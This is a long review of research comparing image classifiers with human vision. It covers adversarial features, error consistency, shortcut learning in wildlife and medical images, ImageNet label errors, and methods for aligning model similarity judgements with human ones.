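In adversarial training, the program perturbs the pictures during training and the network has to classify them correctly anyway, which discourages it from using fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues used a network trained this way to produce pictures that mainly contained the features it relied on. A network trained on those pictures in the ordinary way was accurate and much harder to fool, which suggested that the fragility comes from the training pictures as well as from the network.

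### Useful for one kind of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether the fragile features should be called useful. A meaningless pattern in the corner of every dog picture would also predict the label "dog". They argued that a truly useful feature should help under many kinds of training, including kinds without labels, such as training a diffusion model to remove added noise from pictures.

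Researchers made one set of pictures that contained mainly robust features and another that contained mainly fragile ones, and trained several kinds of network on each. To measure what a network had learned, they added a simple final layer that predicted the labels from its representation, and expressed the accuracy as a share of what the same kind of training achieved with normal pictures. On a set of small ImageNet photographs, the fragile features gave 65% of normal accuracy under supervised learning but only 14% with a diffusion model. The robust features gave 88% under supervised learning and 86% with the diffusion model.

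Li and colleagues call the fragile features shortcuts specific to one kind of training. Their test is somewhat biased towards this result, because they used supervised networks to extract the features. The result also doesn't show that classifiers ignore these features, since classifiers learn from labels and the features worked fairly well for that kind of training. It does weaken the idea that the features are basic properties of cats and dogs that any good system would discover.

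Li and colleagues also retested the pictures that were supposed to contain only robust features. Networks trained on them were much easier to fool when the researchers used a stronger method for finding perturbations. This casts doubt on how cleanly Ilyas and colleagues had separated the two kinds of feature.

### Are people sensitive to them too?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reported that perturbations which transfer well between networks also influence people who see the pictures only briefly. This is relevant to whether people and networks differ in kind, as they would if the perturbations had no effect on people at all. However, with so little viewing time, a perturbation might cause errors simply by covering an important detail.

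Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, each with a different perturbation, and asked a question such as which one looked more like a cat. The photograph might show something else entirely, so neither version was an obvious answer. In one experiment, the first version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the second had the mirror image of that perturbation, which contains just as much noise but has little effect on a network. In another, the two versions were perturbed towards different classes.

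In three experiments with almost 400 participants each, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 54 to 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The effect was larger for stronger perturbations and appeared in every class tested. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that networks which rely more on shape predicted people's choices better. This suggests that people are swayed partly by faint visible structure.

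People are therefore sensitive to some of what is in the perturbations, but they give it very little weight. The same change that slightly shifts a person's choice between two nearly identical pictures makes a network give the object a different label with high confidence. Freiesleben's comment on the panda, that its shape should have outweighed its texture, applies here too.

Another line of research used visibly strange pictures, such as abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people could often anticipate the network's label, and took this as a sign that people and networks prioritize some of the same features. In the hardest version of the task, with 48 labels to choose from, about 90% of participants did better than chance.

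Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed those data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* A participant had to choose the network's label for only two of the 48 pictures to do better than chance. On average, participants chose it for about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 agreed with the network on even half of them. A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looked like a chainlink fence.

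Dujmović and colleagues then varied the labels people could choose from. A network had labelled one picture, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. People can easily pick "volcano" if the other choices have nothing to do with orange curves, but the choice is much harder when the alternatives are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar-looking ones, where guessing would give 25%. People seem to have noticed a general resemblance and used it to rule out unlikely labels, whereas the network singled out one label from 1,000.

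### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner accepts that the fragile features predict labels on new photographs, and notes that several groups of sceptics replicated Ilyas and colleagues' results. The features are therefore not just noise from one training set, but he argues that they may still be artefacts rather than properties of the objects.

An artefact, in this sense, is a pattern that arises from how a system records or processes its input. Lens flare, for example, occurs when sunlight interacts with a camera lens. The bright discs and streaks in the photograph show where the sun was, so they are useful for prediction, but there were no discs in the sky. Buckner gives a similar example from mathematics. When a sum of smooth waves is used to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot is an excellent guide to where the jump is, but it misrepresents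 how high the signal goes.

Neural networks are known to produce patterns of this kind. Early image generators left faint checkerboards in their pictures, which contained some information about where objects' edges were. Engineers traced the checkerboards to the way the generators enlarged an image in overlapping steps, and could then reduce them. Buckner suggests that classifiers may create similar patterns internally, and that these patterns would help predict labels without corresponding to anything in the scene.

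A feature can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. These contrasts may matter a great deal to a bird choosing a mate. A network might detect something real about a cat's coat that people have never noticed, just as networks detect a patient's sex in photographs of the retina.

Buckner recommends telling the two apart by finding out which of a network's design choices produce which features, then checking whether a feature still appears when those choices change. The evidence so far is mixed. Fragile features transfer between networks with different designs, which suggests that they don't depend on the details of one design. But Li and colleagues found that these features are much less useful when the kind of training changes, which suggests that they depend on the task of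 predicting labels.

Buckner also proposes testing features by intervention. If changing a feature changes other things in the world, the feature is probably real. Applied strictly, this test would reject many of the cues that people use, since a cat with trimmed whiskers is still a cat. He allows that the requirement may be too strong, and that some sciences may settle for patterns that hold in many different situations. Whiskers do well by that standard, because cats have them indoors and outdoors, and in photographs from any camera. A pattern that comes from one camera's processing would disappear if the same cat were photographed with another camera.

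## Errors on unfamiliar images

A picture may differ from the ones that labellers saw because it comes from a new camera or another hospital's scanner, or because it is a sketch, a silhouette or a noisy photograph. People can still name the object in most such pictures, so their answers can be compared with the classifier's. Accuracy alone is a poor basis for the comparison, because two observers who each get 80% of the pictures right may fail on quite different ones.

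### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. Two observers, who may be people or models, classify the same pictures, and the researchers record only whether each answer is right. The observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Error consistency is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

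where the expected agreement is what two independent observers with the same accuracies would reach by chance.

Suppose two observers each get 80 out of 100 pictures right. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, so their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 80 pictures, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375, and they are both wrong on 10 pictures instead of 4. A κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means they share no more errors than expected by chance.

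*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. When two observers are equally accurate, κ can be read as the share of pictures on which the second copies the first's result, answering independently on the rest. In the example, that share is 37.5%.

κ is harder to interpret when the person and the model differ in accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 72% of the pictures and a model on 90%. Even if the person misses every picture that the model misses, κ is only 0.44. If the model makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the person does. A low value for a very accurate model may therefore reflect its accuracy rather than a different way of recognising objects.

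Error consistency is also noisy. Even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, and Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000. The measure also ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person calls a cat a dog and a model calls it a bottle, they count as agreeing.

### Distorted pictures

In the first results, the networks' errors resembled each other far more than they resembled people's. Geirhos and colleagues used the pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. Between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, it was 0.711.

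These hybrids put networks that follow texture at a disadvantage. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 models across 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs and photographs with added noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 broad categories, such as "dog" or "chair".

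The best models were at least as accurate as people on most kinds of picture, but people shared more errors with one another than with any model. More accurate models also made more human-like errors on five kinds of picture (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and the shape-texture hybrids), but not on the other twelve. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to these results, the difference between people and models held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

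Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same pictures. If so, two networks of the same design trained on different pictures should share fewer errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures. The researchers report evidence for this, so the errors seem to depend at least as much on the training pictures as on the design.

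Part of the difference between people and models came from the viewing conditions. People see less fine detail when a picture appears only briefly, while the models received every pixel. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures before giving them to an open version of CLIP, without retraining it.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy | Shape chosen over texture |
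|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% | 96% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% | 60% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% | 99% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% | 96% |

Blurring removed more than half of the difference in error consistency between OpenCLIP and people, and raised the model's preference for shape to the human level. Researchers had earlier turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier and suggested that its human-like errors came from learning to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which also removes detail. When they shrank OpenCLIP's pictures the same way, its error consistency rose to 0.35.

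The researchers chose the blur strength that worked best on these same pictures, which could exaggerate the result. However, a filter based on published measurements of human sensitivity to detail did almost as well (0.365). Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which makes a high κ easier to reach. Similar accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Imagen was about as accurate as people and still scored only 0.31.

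Many of OpenCLIP's unusual results therefore seem to come from detail that people in the experiment could hardly see, and this detail made the model both more accurate and less human-like. A model that is much better than people at naming distorted pictures can't also make the same errors. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency with the people in this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and that this maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

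### Mild and severe distortion

An average over all distortions combines pictures that people find easy with pictures that nobody can recognise. It is also unclear how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put the distortions on a common scale by measuring how much each one harmed people's accuracy. The score of a distortion is

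(L(distorted) − L(undistorted)) / s,

where L is the average of ln(a/(1 − a)) over the participants' accuracies a, and s is the standard deviation of the same quantity for undistorted pictures. For undistorted pictures, the average was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and s was 0.28. A distortion that left everyone right half the time would therefore score (0 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −7.6.

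The scores fell into four groups, from distortions that barely affected recognition to those so severe that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues excluded the last group because there is no human answer to match when nobody can recognise the object. They compared 31 models with people under mild and severe distortion, using error consistency and a measure of how often two observers give the same wrong label. They divided each result by the corresponding value for pairs of people.

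The vision-language models (versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP) were the most consistently human-like, but no model came close to the level of agreement between people. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks matched people's errors better than vision transformers did, although the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortion, the transformers matched people's errors about as well as the vision-language models did, and the convolutional networks did worse than both. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and the rankings in its results support the order given here.

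Convolutional networks made fairly human-like errors on slightly noisy pictures, but on very noisy ones their error consistency with people was close to zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion leaves both shape and texture partly intact, so observers who rely on different features can still give the same answers. Severe distortion destroys fine texture first, so a network that depends on texture fails on pictures that people can still recognise.

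These results don't isolate the effect of network design, because the vision-language models were trained on far more pictures than most of the other models, and the group of transformers included EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network. Whatever the cause, a good match under mild distortion is weak evidence of a good match under severe distortion.

### Which categories get confused

Two observers who fail on the same pictures may still favour different wrong answers. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) examined the direction of each confusion in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*. If an observer labels 10% of distorted cat images "dog" but only 4% of distorted dog images "cat", the difference between the two rates is 6 percentage points.

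The researchers calculated this difference for all 120 pairs of 16 categories, under 12 kinds of distortion. They called the share of pairs with any difference "breadth" and the average size of the difference in those pairs "strength".

| | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2% of pairs | 4.2 points |
| Networks | 53.5% of pairs | 14.1 points |

People were slightly biased toward many categories, while the networks put many different objects into a few categories. The most common wrong answer also changed more between distortions for the networks than for people.

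Training on several kinds of noise, or on a single kind of distortion, reduced strength to between 2.5 and 3.0 points, below the human figure. Breadth was still only 50% to 58%. These networks would look similar to people on an overall asymmetry score, although their errors follow a different pattern. Caglar and colleagues also found that CLIP and other models that rank highly on error consistency have narrower patterns than people do.

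The result for strength is more secure than the one for breadth. Breadth counts every difference, however small, so it rises with the number of errors and trials. When the researchers combined all levels of each distortion, breadth for people rose from 71% to 92%. Part of the difference in breadth could therefore come from how much data each comparison included. Strength also separates individual people from the networks. Each person averaged between 2.4 and 4.3 points, while ordinary networks and most of those trained on distorted pictures averaged between 12.1 and 15.4.

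### Shortcuts in the field

Classifiers can fail just as badly on ordinary photographs from a new place as on images that researchers have deliberately distorted. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) studied photographs from 20 automatic wildlife cameras, each fixed in one spot so that its background hardly changes. A network misclassified 19% of new photographs from the cameras used in its training and 41% of photographs from other cameras.

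Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, which suggests that the background caused many of the errors. But even with most of the background gone, the error rate was more than twice as high at new locations, so differences in lighting, distance and viewing angle probably matter too.

Medical classifiers can rely on which hospital an image came from, much as other classifiers rely on an image's background. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from these two sources, but 0.815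 on X-rays from Indiana.

Networks also identified which of the two sources an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. Ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, with no information about their lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined X-rays.

To test whether the network benefited from this difference, Zech and colleagues selected training X-rays so that pneumonia was either equally common in the two sources or ten times as common in one as in the other. The tenfold difference improved results on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but not on those from Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the fall in accuracy alone, because the researchers created the link between hospital and disease themselves.

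Equipment can have the same effect. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues found in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019) that a network could identify the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. It detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. They then built a test set in which patients with and without fractures were similar in age, scanner and other recorded details. On this set, the AUC for detecting fractures was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

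Accuracy on held-out data from the same source could not have revealed any of this. In the combined collection of chest X-rays, a picture from Mount Sinai is more likely to show pneumonia. If the hospital can be identified from the picture, then q(y|x), the chance of each label for that picture, depends on the hospital too, and a network must use the hospital to reach the lowest cross-entropy. Held-out X-rays come from the same hospitals with the same rates of disease, so the shortcut helps on the test as it did in training. A larger test set of this kind would only measure the misleading accuracy more precisely. To expose the shortcut, researchers need pictures in which the hospital no longer predicts the disease.

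### New test sets and larger training sets

Classifiers still work fairly well on some new sets of pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on new pictures collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the old pictures generally did best on the new ones too. Each gain on the old set came with a slightly larger gain on the new one.

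This is good evidence that years of testing on the same pictures had not produced models that were good only at those pictures. It is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the same procedure produced both test sets. If cats tend to appear on sofas in the old set, they will in the new one too, and a model that relies on the sofa to recognize the cat can do well on both.

To build the ObjectNet test set, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, with varied backgrounds and from unusual angles. They reported that classifiers' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet.

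Much of this loss is avoidable. CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with text, and ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet, both classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly. But on ObjectNet, according to the paper that introduced CLIP, CLIP's accuracy was 72.3% and ResNet-101's was 32.6%. On sketches, the figures were 60.2% and 25.2%.

Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out what made CLIP different. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures that CLIP had relabelled, but it was no more robust, so better labels are probably not the reason. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method also did poorly. Across all the models in their study, larger training sets brought the largest gains in accuracy on altered pictures. Training on people's judgements of similarity can also help.

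A larger training set may help partly by making the test less unfamiliar. CLIP's 400 million training pictures came from the internet and probably include many sketches and low-contrast photographs, so its results on sketches don't show how it would handle a kind of picture missing from its training data. *LAION-C* (2025) addresses this problem with a set of distorted pictures intended for models trained on web-scale data. The models' error consistency with people on these pictures ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

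### Hard pictures and wrong labels

Some apparent failures are errors in the labels. Researchers often build difficult test sets from pictures that existing models get wrong, but a model also counts as wrong when its answer is right and the label is mistaken. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how often this happens by running 66 supervised classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and checking the original labels against Volkov and colleagues' new ones.

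Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Of the 1,892 pictures that all 66 classifiers missed, 61% had wrong labels. The share of wrong labels among the pictures that remain is

θ = πc/f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the full set, c is the share of mislabelled pictures that remain and f is the share of all pictures that remain. Here f is about 3.8%, which makes c about a fifth. By the same calculation, fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled pictures remain. Keeping only what every classifier misses is therefore an efficient way to collect labelling mistakes.

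Many of the remaining pictures with correct labels showed several objects, and the classifiers may have named one other than the labelled object. Only 11% of the remaining pictures were correctly labelled, had a single labelled object and showed nothing that any classifier named. Someone building a hard test set would want these pictures.

The published test sets differ in how often their labels are wrong. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of the pictures he could check in that half had no correct label among the accepted answers. For ImageNet-A, one person who labelled a sample without seeing any model's answers judged 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The sample was small, with 140 usable answers and another 60 pictures that the labeller found unclear. The test sets probably differ because people selected clear pictures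 of single objects for ImageNet-A from those that models had failed on.

Hard images remain difficult for classifiers after the labels are corrected. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% when Guo accepted just the classes that people had found in each picture. The model gained credit for some answers but lost it for others that had matched a wrong label. Guo also examined the validation pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed. A separate group of 36 models got 22% of these right, but 44% of the 444 pictures that were judged in both of two relabelling projects to show only the labelled class. Wrong and ambiguous labels had exaggerated the models' failures, but they still got more than half of the clear pictures wrong.

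This problem affects the studies of error consistency less because they use only 16 broad categories, so a terrier whose ImageNet label names the wrong breed still counts as a dog.

### Where current models stand

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including recent commercial models that accept images, on 80 silhouettes and compared them with ten people who had seen the same pictures. Of these models, 34 were more accurate than people.

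Four commercial models, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, matched the average error consistency between two people on these silhouettes. The other 30 models that were more accurate than people fell short, typically reaching about 78% of the human value. Accuracy only weakly predicted how human-like a model's errors were. For example, SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and came close to the human value for error consistency.

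The best recent models can therefore match people's errors on at least one kind of unfamiliar picture, which none of the models in Xu and colleagues' study came close to doing overall. The evidence is still thin, because 80 pictures is far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend. Also, more accurate models already made more human-like errors in 2021 on five kinds of picture, including silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi did not test noisy or low-contrast pictures, on which more accurate models had not made more human-like errors.

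## How models and people group things

Two observers can give every picture the same label and still disagree about which pictures are alike. Someone who correctly labels a lizard, a dog and a fern would usually also say that the lizard has more in common with the dog than with the fern. A classifier's representations contain this kind of information, which its labels leave out. The classifier represents each picture as a point in a space, and researchers can compare the distances between points with people's judgements of similarity.

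### The odd one out

Psychologists often measure similarity by showing people three pictures and asking which one is least like the other two. A vision network can't answer this question, so researchers infer an answer from its representations of the pictures. The two pictures with the closest representations form a pair, and the third is the odd one out.

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) measures how close two representations are by their dot product, which multiplies their matching numbers and adds the results. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example from this research with a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the vision models pick the cat. Lampinen and Greff attribute the models' choice to superficial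 features such as background colour and texture.

Suppose a network describes each picture by two numbers, one for how much the animal looks like a mammal and one for how sandy the background is. The fox is (1, 3), the starfish (0, 3) and the cat (1, 0). The dot product is 9 for the fox and starfish, 1 for the fox and cat, and 0 for the starfish and cat. The fox and starfish are the most similar pair, so the cat is the odd one out. Multiplying the first number by ten in every picture raises the dot product for the fox and cat to 100, which makes the starfish the odd one out. The original numbers already included the information about mammals, but the background had more weight. So when a network chooses differently from people, that doesn't show it lacks the information they use.

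### Sharp boundaries and weak groups

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet made from ImageNet pictures. In "class-boundary" triplets, two pictures come from one category and the third from another. In "coarse-grained" triplets, each picture comes from a different category, so people have to decide which two belong together more broadly. In "fine-grained" triplets, all three come from the same category.

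Five people judged each triplet, and a model's score is how often its choice matched the majority's. Guessing would score 33.3%. For comparison, the researchers calculated how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four. The table's figures come from the preprint of the same study, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024).

| | Learned from | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class boundary |
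|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |
| ViT-L (largest) | ImageNet labels | 35.45% | 40.75% | 93.67% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.10% | 46.04% | 88.73% |
| ViT-S (smallest) | ImageNet labels | 40.08% | 51.30% | 92.23% |
| DINOv1 | ImageNet pictures without labels | 52.44% | 62.92% | 90.09% |
| DINOv2 | Other pictures without labels | 57.38% | 57.72% | 89.74% |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 46.88% | 53.44% | 81.96% |

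ViT-L, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, had the best score on class boundaries and the worst on broad groups, where it was barely better than guessing. The text of the published article gives the lowest score on broad groups as 36.09%, but that is ViT-B's score.

People often disagreed about the broad groups too. They were told they could judge by what the pictures meant or by how they looked, so many of these triplets probably have no settled answer. Even so, a typical person matched the majority far more often than ViT-L did.

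Some newer models do better. Muttenthaler and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that accepts both text and pictures, the question in words. It scored 61.3% on the coarse-grained triplets, almost the same as people. The score came from the model's answers, not its representations, so it doesn't show that the model's internal distances are like people's.

### Why labels would produce this pattern

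If a classifier gives "lizard" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a lizard, its cross-entropy loss is the same whether the other 0.1 goes to "dog" or to "fern", because the label doesn't record that a lizard is an animal. The loss falls when the network separates lizards from every other class, but placing lizards nearer to dogs than to plants doesn't reduce it further.

A network could still learn broad groups as a by-product, if features such as legs and eyes helped it to recognise many kinds of animal. But colour, texture and background also help to predict labels, and they group images differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that ViT-B represented lizards similarly to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures and backgrounds.

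The labels carry some information about similarity when people confuse two classes. If labellers often mix up two breeds of terrier, the prediction with the lowest loss splits its probability between them, which favours similar representations of the two breeds. But nobody mistakes a lizard for a dog, so such confusions can't teach a network that both are animals.

The comparison between DINOv1 and ViT-B supports this explanation. Both are vision transformers of the same size that learned from ImageNet's pictures, but DINOv1 didn't use the labels. It scored 16 points higher on broad groups and about the same on class boundaries. The training methods also differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

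Labels can't be the only cause, because DINOv1 and SigLIP also fell well short of people on broad groups. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that many training methods have a similar weakness, since they mainly reward a model for telling close matches apart. Changing the list of classes didn't solve the problem. Ecoset, a set of photographs in 565 classes, was designed in the hope of producing more human-like models, but a ResNet-50 trained on it scored 44.98% on broad groups, compared with 46.46% for one trained on ImageNet.

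### Teaching a model to group as people do

The existing THINGS dataset has 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people, but they cover only 1,854 pictures. According to Lampinen and Greff, a powerful model trained directly on so few pictures soon overfits them and loses many of its earlier skills. The researchers therefore used the human answers to train a teacher model, which produced judgements about many more pictures.

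The teacher was a large version of SigLIP. Muttenthaler and colleagues left its weights unchanged and learned a linear transformation of its representations, x′ = Wx + b. This transformation reweights and mixes the existing numbers, much as multiplying by ten did in the example of the fox. They fitted W and b to estimates of how likely people were to choose each pair, which raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.70%. Because people disagree with each other, the highest possible accuracy is 66.67%.

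The researchers then used the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet's pictures into 500 clusters, and drew ten million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave every possible pair a probability. If S is the dot product of two transformed representations, the probability that pictures 1 and 2 belong together is

exp(S₁₂) / (exp(S₁₂) + exp(S₁₃) + exp(S₂₃)).

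The resulting dataset is called AligNet. In the last step, other models, called students, were trained on AligNet to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

After this training, every student scored between 65.70% and 68.60% on the coarse-grained triplets, above the 61.92% for people. A model that predicts the majority can outscore individuals for the same reason that a classifier can be more accurate than its labellers, so the higher scores don't mean that the models understand the groups better than people do.

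Two partial versions of the method help show where the improvement came from. One applied only a linear transformation to each model, and the other trained students to copy a teacher that had not been adjusted to human judgements.

| Coarse-grained score | Original | Linear transformation only | Copying the unadjusted teacher | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 35.45% | 41.84% | 57.75% | 68.60% |
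| ViT-B | 36.10% | 40.96% | 56.15% | 67.72% |
| DINOv2 | 57.38% | 66.09% | 49.37% | 68.56% |
| SigLIP | 46.88% | 68.17% | 51.72% | 68.47% |

A linear transformation gave SigLIP almost the entire improvement, so its representations already contained most of the information needed for broad groups. ViT-L improved by only six points, which suggests that training on labels had left much less of that information in an easily usable form. The method penalised drastic changes to the representation space, so a more flexible transformation might have recovered more of the information.

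For ViT-L and ViT-B, about two thirds of the gain came from copying a model trained on pictures with text, without any odd-one-out answers from people. For DINOv2, copying the same model made the score worse, and the human judgements were essential.

The full method also helped with ordinary classification. The researchers gave the models one labelled example of each class and tested them on ten datasets. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases, and DINOv2's accuracy on pictures of pets rose 2.7-fold. If a model represents animals close together, one picture of a lizard is a better guide to what else counts as an animal.

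Each student also did better than its original version when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a class than the training pictures. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from human judgements and how much from the teacher's wider training.

### Human concepts or one more prediction

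The aligned models learned from millions of synthetic answers, which the teacher had produced from human ones. Their loss, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is lowest when their probabilities equal the teacher's. Successful training should therefore make the models closely match people on odd-one-out questions, and such a match could mean only that they now predict another kind of human judgement.

Results on other tasks are better evidence of a deeper change. The correlation between ViT-B's similarities and people's ratings of pairs of varied objects rose from 0.09 to 0.70. The students also became less certain about the triplets that took people longer to judge, although their training didn't include response times. On the coarse-grained triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times was at most 0.18 before training and at least 0.48 afterwards.

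*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with their originals and found that the AligNet versions were also better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The average correlation rose modestly, from 0.352 to 0.404, although the models had not trained on brain data.

When Muttenthaler and colleagues compared models with people's ratings within single categories, the full method helped with animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables. They suggest this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. If so, the models learned more about the kinds of things people had judged than about how people group things in general.

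In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues tested whether neural networks' representations predict how people learn. In one task, 91 people delivered pictured gifts to two dinosaurs and had to work out which kind each dinosaur liked. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In another task, 82 people chose between pictures to earn rewards that depended on the same properties. For each of 86 networks, the researchers trained a simple model on the network's representations, one picture at a time, and checked how well it predicted people's choices.

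The study included networks from three earlier methods for making representations more human-like. None of the methods consistently improved the predictions, and versions of CLIP without such training did best. This is a little surprising, because the hidden rules came from dimensions that other researchers had derived from human similarity judgements, and that should have favoured networks trained on such judgements. AligNet wasn't tested and might do better. Still, the result shows that a model can move closer to people's similarity judgements without becoming better at predicting how they use what they see.

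People also group the same objects differently in different situations. A dog belongs with a wolf if the question is about anatomy, and with a cat if it is about pets. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that similarity can't be a fixed distance, because people's judgements depend on context and on the order in which they compare things. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still predict judgements well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't take context into account.

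The aligned models have therefore learned something about how people group things that carries over to new pictures and tasks. This is more than memorising answers but less than having the concept "animal" as people do. Similarity scores don't show whether a network has a separate feature for animals or only many small cues that happen to group them together. There is some sign that the kind of similarity matters here. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six models and found that those closer to people's broad similarity judgements had features that people found easier to understand.

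### Predicting labels or modelling pictures

If rewarding only the label is part of the problem, a different training goal might help. A generative model learns which pictures are likely to occur, and some generative models had seemed more human-like than ordinary classifiers. But they usually also differed from those classifiers in design, size and training data, and Wolff and colleagues' blurring experiment had shown that such comparisons can mislead.

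Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied only the goal. They used joint energy-based models, in which one network does both jobs. Like any classifier, the network computes a score f(x, y) for every label y and converts the scores to probabilities. Adding up exp f(x, y) over all the labels gives a measure of how likely the picture itself is. Training then maximises

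α × (fit to the pictures) + (1 − α) × (fit to the labels),

after a correction that keeps one part from swamping the other. With α = 0, the network learns only to predict labels, and with α = 1, it learns only to model pictures. The researchers trained 11 networks across this range and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best α | Result at or near the best mix |
|---|---|---|
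| Similarity of distorted image patches | 0.6 | Best at choosing the patch people find closer to the original |
| Judging how glossy a surface is | 0.5 | Closer to people than both networks in an earlier study |
| Spread of people's labels in CIFAR-10H | 0.8 | Lowest cross-entropy of the series |
| Error consistency with people | 0.5–0.6 | Higher than at either extreme |
| Shape against texture | 0.5–0.6 | Shape in nearly 70% of choices (people 96%) |
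| Regions people marked in ClickMe | 0.3 | Closest match to people's maps |

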